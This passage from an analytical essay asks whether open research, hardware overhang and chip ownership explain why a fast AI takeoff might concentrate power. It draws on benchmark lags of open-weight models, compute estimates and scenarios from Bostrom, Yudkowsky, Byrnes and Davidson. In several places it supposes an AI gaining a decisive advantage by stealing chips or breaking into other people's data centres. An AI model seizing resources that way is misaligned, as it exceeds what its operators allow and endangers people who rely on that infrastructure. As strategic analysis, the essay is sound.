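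Openness could still pass the test through its effect on profits. If secrecy lets the leading developers earn more, and they spend the money on research and chips, then secrecy would bring both faster progress and fewer winners. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leaders' profit margins. So far this has not happened. Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private, added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, while open models were catching up faster than before. Akcigit and Ates's model of American business is also evidence against the profit argument, because less copying led to less innovation in it. The profit effect may become important later, but it only weakly supports openness as the cause of the pairing of speed and concentration.

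### When only one insight is missing

Bostrom describes an exception in which openness helps a small group take control. In a completely closed world, each group has to make every necessary discovery itself, so large groups have an advantage out of proportion to their size, unless the successful design is extremely simple. In an open world, everyone draws on the same body of ideas and the winner only has to add the last one, so a group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size.

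Suppose one laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a hundred small groups have 10 each. If each one's chance of producing the winner is proportional to its size, the small groups together have a 50 per cent chance, because they employ half of all the researchers. If the chance instead rises faster than size, for example with the square of size, the laboratory counts for 1,000,000 and each small group for 100, so the small groups together have a chance of about 1 per cent.

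The exception also requires a hardware overhang, meaning spare computing power that exists before the software that can use it. A small group with the last insight could then immediately run its AI on a large scale. The result would be a fast, unipolar takeoff after years of open research.

This scenario fits the pairing, but its speed comes from the spare hardware and the missing insight, not from openness. Takeoff would be just as sudden if a large, secretive company found that insight. Openness mainly changes who is likely to win. The winner must also keep the final discovery to itself, because if it published that too, everyone with access to the spare hardware could use it.

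If hardware is scarce, openness favours whoever owns the most of it. Bostrom thought in 2017 that this would tie power over AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. He also thought a single company was more likely to make a critical breakthrough alone than to gain control of most of the world's computing power, which would make secret ideas a more likely source of concentrated power than hardware.

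### Does progress stay in one place?

How much openness matters depends partly on whether developers can use one another's improvements. Yudkowsky and Hanson have long disagreed about this. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky contrasts countries with species. Poorer countries can grow quickly by importing technology, which stops the leading country from pulling further ahead. Chimpanzees could not import the genetic changes that made human ancestors more intelligent, so the gap kept widening.

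Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to resemble the species, with one project's AI improving in ways that its rivals cannot copy. Hanson expects it to be more like the countries, with many AIs of similar ability trading with and learning from one another.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree in part about how an AI would pay for its research. Most people keep the economy running and only a few are scientists, and Yudkowsky imagines Hanson asking why AIs would be different. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could earn money from simple tasks that need little of its computing power. But if many AIs could do the same tasks, they would compete for the work and drive down the pay. Yudkowsky replies that an AI far ahead of the others could still devote much more of its computing power to science. This may explain how a lead grows, but it assumes that one AI already has a lead.

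His argument about pooling knowledge does not depend on that assumption. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The team played far better than its best members, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky points out that the players could not copy a skill or a line of analysis directly from one brain to another, as AIs probably could. He adds that Kasparov apparently read the team's online discussions during the game, which makes the game weaker evidence.

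If Yudkowsky is right about pooling, copies of one AI could share everything they learn, while rival projects would exchange only what they publish, sell or leak. A single project might then outperform a larger group of competitors. Allowing for how inefficiently people work together, he suspects a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as all of humanity applies to the relevant scientific problems.

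So far, AI developers have behaved more like countries than species. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. Bostrom notes that ideas also spread when staff and interns move between organisations. A company whose own AI did most of the research would lose fewer ideas this way, so Yudkowsky's picture could become more accurate as AI takes over the work.

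Byrnes doubts that openness would prevent concentration even if governments required it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he considers banning closed-source AI to stop one AI from overpowering all the others, and raises three objections. The ban would make takeoff even faster, because more people would be working on the new kind of AI at once. Governments could not enforce it against a small group with a few chips. And the first AI to gain an advantage could use it to gain more, for example by stealing chips and using them to become better at stealing chips.

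The first objection is consistent with Bostrom's view that openness speeds things up. The third contradicts him, because it implies that open research could still end with a single winner. That outcome requires small initial advantages to grow faster than others can copy the method. If a hundred groups received the method on the same day, a lead of only hours might have to be enough for one of them to win.

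Byrnes also thinks a deliberate slowdown would require secrecy. One group or alliance would need to be far ahead and keep its algorithms hidden, so it could use its lead to test the system in small steps. He expects this to lengthen takeoff by months at most. Secrecy would then slow takeoff while concentrating power, which again reverses the pairing of fast takeoff with concentrated power.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

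The history of open-weight models gives some idea of how long a technical advantage lasts. *How far behind are open models?* measures about 110 lags on 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. Each lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold score and the first open-weight model passing the same one. The thresholds are usually 5 percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched several of o1-preview's scores, on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

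Other groups combine many tests into one score before comparing dates. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects findings from the group's own index, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Two government bodies run their own tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, about an open-weight model from a company in Beijing.

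| Source | Date | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
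| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The gap between public and private tests suggests that some open models look better than they are. Developers can train a model on the questions in a public test, or on very similar ones, without making it equally good at other work. Z.ai, for example, rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But on an uncontaminated test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

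Private tests have their own biases, which may exaggerate the lag. OpenAI funded one of the private mathematics tests and has access to most of its problems. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them slightly badly. But *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag is even longer in real work, because large closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

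The result depends on the task, even within one field. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and found GLM-5.2 about as good as the best models released four months earlier. It also tested them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, but this kind of long, independent work is closer to what an AI would need to do to gain power.

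### What the lag leaves out

All of these figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open model, not how long open models will need to match today's best closed one. On 3 December 2026, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337 on Raschka's chosen index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, but the lag would still have been 93 days if it had scored 500. The lag therefore cannot show a sudden jump by the leader until followers start to catch up, even though such a jump could make one developer dominant.

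The same lag in time leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder in 2026, measured how long human experts need for the hacking tasks that AI can complete. It found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, so open models can complete tasks about half as long. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, closed models would be ten doublings ahead and could complete tasks about 1,000 times as long.

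The crucial uncertainty in the gap formula is whether the lag would stay the same, and the recent evidence is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models catch up with the first leading model of each era in half the time they needed in the previous one. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first model of the era of step-by-step reasoning. In the current era of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

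*How far behind are open models?* finds the opposite trend, with the lag growing since January 2025. Both results can be true, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match the model that opened an era, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. With only three eras, the halving could also be a coincidence.

Cloutier and colleagues' figures let us roughly compare how fast followers copy with how fast leaders progress. The leading laboratories released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Catching up therefore took about 2.2 release intervals in the reasoning era and about 3 to 3.6 in the agent era. Followers have become much faster, but the leaders seem to have sped up slightly more. Releases differ in size, so this is weak evidence that faster progress has begun to widen the gap in ability.

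The lead that matters most for polarity is the first developer's lead over the next one, open or closed, and this lead is also shorter than the lag of open models. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 158, 157 and 156, with widely overlapping margins of error, so three companies were practically level. Without open models, power over AI would still have been divided among several companies, though among far fewer people.

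### Models the public cannot use

Measured lags start when a closed model comes out, but its developer has had it for longer. The true lead is

true lead = measured lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Suppose that the measured lag is 120 days, the closed developer waited 114 days, and the open developer waited 30. The true lead is then 204 days, or nearly seven months instead of four.

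In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview version of Mythos to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software, but it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding new flaws was unclear.

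In July, CAISI compared Mythos Preview, a restricted model, with public models. One of its tests gives a model known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets in building an attack. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, the public models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 41 and 38 per cent, and GLM-5.2, the best open model, scored 21 per cent. GLM-5.2 was almost twice as far behind Mythos Preview as it was behind GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles.

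Restricted release, a middle course between secrecy and openness, keeps a dangerous ability from most people while helping some prepare for when others have it. AISI describes the lag of open models as a window for defenders with access to the best closed systems. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's race between two AIs, better-prepared defences shorten the laggard's defence time, which makes a single winner less likely. A developer can therefore use its lead in a way that spreads power, as long as the organisations it helps include its potential rivals or victims.

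### How followers catch up

A follower can learn from a closed model without seeing its weights or code. In distillation, the follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The original model's owner can forbid this in its terms of use and block suspicious accounts, but it can't sell access to the model without showing customers the answers.

It is hard to know how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and the suspicion is unproven. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), the newsletter Interconnects explains the success of Z.ai's next model more simply, by saying that the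 company is very good at its work. Its researchers have been developing this family of models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

If followers in a fast takeoff depend on distillation, the leader can slow them down at any time by no longer selling access to its best model. Hiding the model will have less effect if they depend on their own skill, because they can rediscover most of what it contains. Restricted releases offer a natural test, since followers had months to learn from GPT-5.5 but could not freely query Mythos Preview. AISI warns that how quickly open models matched earlier systems does not predict how soon they will match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

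Distillation also works better for catching up than for overtaking, because a model that learns only from another model's answers is unlikely to surpass it. Distillation can keep many developers close behind the leader, but if the leader suddenly stops supplying answers, followers need their own research to keep improving.

### Is secrecy a result of speed?

Openness is partly a response to how AI develops, so takeoff speed may influence how secretive research is, rather than the reverse. When Bostrom wrote in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had said in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it.

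By July 2026 OpenAI was selling access to its best models and keeping their weights private. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate. A commercial leader has an obvious interest in that view, but a newcomer trying to weaken the leaders would not share that interest.

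Developers also keep models secret because they are dangerous, and the danger grows with the models' abilities. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview after the model's hacking skill jumped. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes other American laboratories slowing their releases over security risks. Even Z.ai, which normally gives its models away, at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. If moderate jumps lead developers to restrict access, a fast takeoff would probably lead to much stricter secrecy.

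This suggests that faster progress makes models more valuable and more dangerous, so developers restrict access, followers copy more slowly, and power becomes more concentrated. Secrecy would then be a step between speed and concentration, not a common cause of both.

Competition complicates this chain because it gives developers reasons both to hide their methods and to release their products. So far, it has led to more frequent releases. The average time between the leaders' releases fell from 213 days in Cloutier and colleagues' first era to 51 in their third, while open models were catching up more quickly. AI developers today also need enormous computing power, and they pay for much of it by selling access to their models, which exposes those models to copying.

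A new paradigm could remove that pressure. The small group in Byrnes's scenario needs only a few chips, so it has no customers and its rivals have nothing to distil. A paradigm change would then concentrate power partly by making secrecy practical. Openness would be part of how paradigm change works rather than a rival explanation.

Followers often release their models openly because they lack hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Krywko suggests that Moonshot wanted other organisations to run K3 on their own machines, which would spread it far beyond what Moonshot's hardware could support. Only those with enough computing power could run the model on a large scale, even though anyone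 would be free to download it.

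## Does the supply of hardware explain it?

Chips determine how many copies of a powerful AI can run and who can run them, so their supply could affect both takeoff speed and polarity. The best-known argument for this effect is based on hardware overhang, the spare computing power that would let Bostrom's small group immediately run its AI on a large scale.

### How late software makes takeoff sudden

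A hardware overhang builds up if chips keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the right algorithm. By the time they find it, the world may have enough chips to run many copies of a human-level AI, and whoever has the software can start using them at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with the case where the software comes first. The earliest powerful AI would then be very expensive to run, so it would stay rare for a while.

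The size of the effect depends on a simple ratio:

copies of the AI = chips available ÷ chips needed per copy

Suppose a human-level AI needs 1,000 chips, and the largest project can afford 1,000, so it can run one copy. If researchers instead find the same software 20 years later, and the computing power a given budget buys has doubled every two years, the project can run about 1,000 copies on the first day.

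Spare hardware can also make a single AI think faster. Salamon (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, lists speed and copying among four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI. Software runs faster on faster chips, while biological brains run at a fixed rate. If software holds AI back, then by the time human-level AI is developed, there may already be hardware that lets it think far faster than a human.

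Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, used this reasoning to connect the arrival date of AI with takeoff speed. They began with an older argument by AI researchers such as Hans Moravec that computers would cheaply exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, that the software would follow within two more decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. The step from hardware to software is the weak one, because people can have good hardware without knowing how to write the software.

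Sandberg's summary of his conference talk with Shulman, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), reports that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet AI had not improved nearly as dramatically. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger gains. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights, and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

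If the software is fairly easy to develop, human-level AI will arrive as soon as some giant project can afford the hardware. That project will have few spare chips to run more copies, so its AI can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If the software is hard to develop, AI will arrive late, when chips are abundant, and an intelligence explosion could be rapid and sharp. Sandberg thought it was difficult to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

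Sandberg also expected a late, sharp takeoff to bring strong first-mover advantages and a temptation to compromise on safety. Late software would therefore pass the direction test, since it would make takeoff faster and power more concentrated. But Sandberg argues for the speed in detail and only asserts the first-mover advantage, which depends on how the first mover obtains the spare chips.

Since 2010, AI has looked more like the early, hardware-limited case. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers now use some of the largest computing clusters. But unlike the AI that Shulman and Sandberg imagined, a language model takes far more computing power to train than to run. A developer that has just trained a human-level model could use the same chips to run a great many copies of it, so there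 can be an overhang even when the software arrives early.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The estimates range from 500 million tokens (fragments of words) a second for tasks with very long inputs to 20 billion for short ones. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thought users would accept, the chips could run roughly 14 million to 570 million copies at once. If better training alone made a model of this size as capable as a human expert, existing chips could run millions of copies of it.

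### Spare chips enlarge a jump

An overhang can end gradually. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the late but smooth takeoff that Sandberg found hard to defend. If AI approaches human level in small steps, developers learn to use more of the available computing power on the way, and the overhang shrinks. The overhang produces a sudden change only when something else, such as the discovery of a missing gear, causes a jump in ability. It then makes the jump much larger, because the new system can immediately use all the hardware that earlier systems could not.

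Suppose spare chips could increase the work AI does a thousandfold. If researchers find ways to use twice as many chips every six months, the increase takes ten doublings, or five years. If a single insight lets one program use all the chips, the increase takes only as long as installing the program. The stock of hardware is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why one takeoff is faster.

A jump can also happen when hardware is the last thing needed. The project gives a deliberately cartoonish example in which more computing power raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99 to 99.9 per cent. The smaller model can plan only a day ahead and write news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run companies, even though progress on the test looks steady. The first developer to afford the larger model would gain a huge advantage because chips are scarce. Hardware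 can therefore favour a single winner whether it is plentiful or scarce.

The number of copies that can run also depends on how many chips each copy needs. An algorithm that needs a thousandth of the chips has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in chips. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about seven years, while a new paradigm could have the same effect in a day.

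Byrnes's brain-like AGI is an extreme case because he expects one copy to need about as much computing power as a gaming GPU. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. An H100 is more powerful than a gaming GPU, so those chips could run at least 20 million of Byrnes's AIs. This would be an enormous overhang, but most of it would come from the new algorithm's efficiency. In this case, hardware adds to the effect of paradigm change and is not a rival explanation.

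Some people concluded from the overhang argument that developers should build advanced AI as quickly as possible. They reasoned that if the smartest AIs always needed nearly all the world's hardware, no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this plan suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems. That objection would hold even if racing did make takeoff smoother.

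### The same chips with one owner or ten

How much hardware exists and who owns it can have quite different effects. Suppose the world has 10 million chips, a human-level AI needs 1,000 of them, and one company invents the software.

| Who controls the chips | Inventor's copies | Copies each rival can run once it has the software | Inventor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inventor owns them all | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |
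| Ten companies, including the inventor, own a tenth each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Ten companies own a tenth each, but the inventor rents half of its rivals' chips | 5,500 | 500 | 55% |

In the second case, the inventor dominates only until its nine rivals get the software. In the third, the inventor stays eleven times as strong as any rival even after they get the software. An inventor that can rent chips quickly may not need to own many.

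Concentrated ownership also makes the start of takeoff more abrupt, because a sole owner of the chips can run 10,000 copies immediately, while one of ten equal owners can run only 1,000. Ownership therefore passes the direction test in this example. Its effect on speed shrinks, though, if the inventor rents chips or its rivals soon copy the software. Without a jump in the software, ownership would help determine who leads, but there would be little reason to expect it to make takeoff fast.

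Divided ownership of hardware can even help a newcomer win. If a small group with no chips makes the discovery, a company that owns all the hardware can refuse to rent it any or demand the software in return. But if ten companies own the hardware, they compete for customers, and the group needs only one of them to agree. The discovery could then lead to a fast takeoff controlled by a group that owned no hardware.

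*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* mentions that a leading project might also get computing power by seizing it, as Byrnes's chip-stealing AI would. If an AI can break into other people's data centres, how secure the chips are matters more than who legally owns them.

A larger total supply of hardware can make a jump larger, but it also makes computing power cheaper, which lets more developers take part. If nothing else changes, more hardware therefore tends to make takeoff both faster and more widely shared, so it fails the direction test.

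### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Ownership of AI computing power is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned about a quarter. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, though this figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that they rent abroad. Trade records suggest that smugglers may have moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, but that is too little to close the gap.

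The companies that own the chips often don't build the best AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Computing power used, in millions of H100s | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of the chips |
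|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | SpaceXAI |

The largest user had less than three times as much computing power as the fifth-largest, and the uncertainty is too great to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead. Computing power is therefore spread over several closely competing companies, but its distribution among states is much closer to unipolar because all five companies are American.

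Developers can even rent chips from direct rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. So real companies can do what the inventor does in the third row of the example. But a company might refuse to rent to a rival it knew was about to overtake everyone, and a takeoff of a few weeks would leave little time to negotiate.

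Ownership may matter most in such a takeoff because it gives a company control over chips that others are using. Google and Amazon could, in principle, take back computing power from Anthropic when a contract ended, or sooner if they were willing to break it. A developer that rents nearly all its computing power could lose its lead this way even if it had the best software.

### Are any chips spare?

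The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent. If it had suddenly invented a far better AI and obtained every other AI chip in the world, its computing power would have grown roughly seven- to tenfold. That is a large advantage, but the thousandfold increases that make the overhang argument dramatic are far larger, and only much more efficient software could produce them.

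The remaining chips are already in use, running weaker language models, generating images and video, or choosing the posts and advertisements that people see on social media. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain, because it comes from indirect signs such as the number of tokens Google processes, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models are. But the cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which also suggests that demand is outgrowing supply. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Reed Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, reports that several leading laboratories told him they feared they had bought too little computing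 power.

This does not rule out an overhang. AI Impacts' definition requires only that somebody could divert the chips to powerful AI, and a chip that now recommends videos could later run an AI scientist. If the AI scientist is worth more than the recommendations, its developer can outbid the chip's current user. But acquiring chips this way takes money and time, so scarcity makes it harder for a small group to control much of the world's hardware, and gives an advantage to developers who already have plenty of chips.

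Supply is still growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when Epoch AI finds it rose roughly sixfold. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power, largely because newer chips suit this work better. The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

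The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In a scenario Epoch AI considers, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total. They double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chipmakers can supply them.

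Concentrating most of the chips in two companies would also concentrate power and use up the spare hardware that makes a sudden takeoff possible. Neither company could then multiply its computing power several times over after a breakthrough just by taking chips from others. If their software also improved gradually, the result would be a slow takeoff with power in few hands. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers will slow the growth of their computing power, dominate the industry, or both.

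### What it costs to compete

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training a model, but the cost can be roughly estimated. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost around $700 million. The largest runs since then have probably cost more.

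Many companies and governments could pay for one large training run, but few could pay for all the computing needed to stay at the frontier. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. It planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The New Carlisle data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic, for a time the largest in the world, cost around $35 billion and has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s.

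But the price of matching an older model falls quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI within a year. A follower with little money can therefore have today's best abilities if it waits, although the leaders will have better models by then.

### Can a fixed budget catch up?

Whether waiting is enough depends on how we measure ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer, which spends exponentially more on computing each year, with a "meek" one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so both have more effective computing power every year:

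meek developer after t years = C × (a × h)ᵗ

frontier developer after t years = C × (s × a × h)ᵗ

C is their starting computing power. Each year, algorithms improve by a factor a, hardware improves by a factor h, and the frontier developer's spending grows by a factor s. The gap in computing power therefore grows without limit, though the gap in ability may not.

Suppose the meek developer's effective computing power grows fourfold a year and the frontier developer's sixteenfold. Suppose also that the length of tasks at which their AIs succeed half the time grows with the square root of computing power, and that an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment of a task. Both start with AIs that succeed at half of all one-hour tasks.

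| Year | Task length, meek | Task length, frontier | Success at one-hour tasks, meek | Success at one-hour tasks, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 71% | 84% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 64 hours | 92% | 99% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 1,024 hours | 98% | 99.9% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap between the two AIs widens to 13 percentage points after a year and then shrinks to about 2. But measured by the length of the tasks they can do, the frontier developer's AI goes from twice as good as the other to 32 times as good.

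Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes in the long run if a measure has an upper limit, as a success rate does. If the measure has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Hardly any useful measure grows so slowly. Even a limited measure often has an unlimited counterpart. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability adds less than one percentage point but cuts errors to a tenth, which matters a great deal in a task of a thousand steps. Under a standard scaling law for language models, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power.

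For polarity, it matters whether power means reaching a fixed level of ability or outperforming rivals. Once an AI can reliably help somebody make a dangerous virus, further improvement may add little to the harm, so followers eventually pose much the same threat. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, and a supercomputer would hardly do better against a human, but it would still beat the smartphone.

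Gaining a decisive strategic advantage is closer to winning a contest between chess programs, because it depends on being stronger than one's rivals. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier developer may keep winning such contests even when its advantage is tiny. But if followers only need to be good enough to defend themselves, catching up to that level may keep power divided.

The mathematics also assumes that every developer benefits from the same improvements in algorithms and hardware. If the leader keeps its best algorithms secret, the others take longer to catch up, but they still do so on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress reaches them. In the example, though, the gap on one-hour tasks is larger after one year than after three or five, so a one-year takeoff would end with the meek developer still far behind. An AI that speeds up its owner's research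 may also do little to make chips cheaper for anyone else.

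## Does it depend on whether ideas, chips or factories limit progress?

AI can improve through better software, better chips or more chips. Whichever of these limits progress most is the bottleneck, and it could affect both takeoff speed and how concentrated AI power becomes. A company can install better software in hours, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Making an advanced chip also takes companies in several countries, while one company can keep its best algorithms to itself.

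### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and data, which produce AI that is better at finding more. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI chip designers. In the chip production loop, robots mine raw materials and build and run chip factories, and the extra chips power AI that designs better robots.

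The main delay in the software loop is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though refining an existing model takes much less time. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but making the chips in large numbers takes far longer, and building new factories takes years. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, which suggests that factories need about a year to make as many chips as already exist.

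Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI developers have direct access to their own employees' work. Chip researchers work at other companies and pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, so AI developers will find it harder to collect training data from them. Chip production comes last because it requires advanced robots.

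If the software loop is strong enough by itself, it produces a software explosion. An AI-technology explosion also requires better chips, and a full-stack explosion requires more factories as well. The table shows the room for growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

| Type of explosion | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Distribution of power |
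|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold | Potentially very concentrated |
| AI-technology | Many months, to make new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | More distributed |
| Full-stack | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10²³-fold | Broadly distributed |

Progress accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the result. If doubling the effort put into software makes AI 2.3 times as efficient, the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. That is more than the next doubling of effort requires, so the next doubling of efficiency comes sooner. If efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson and colleagues' central estimate for software is close to the dividing line, at 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

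The record for chips is better. Each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although AI that did only the thinking part of that research would achieve less. Factories are the surest case, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots lets them build even more. All three probabilities are rough estimates that leave out regulation and conflict, which could slow any of the loops.

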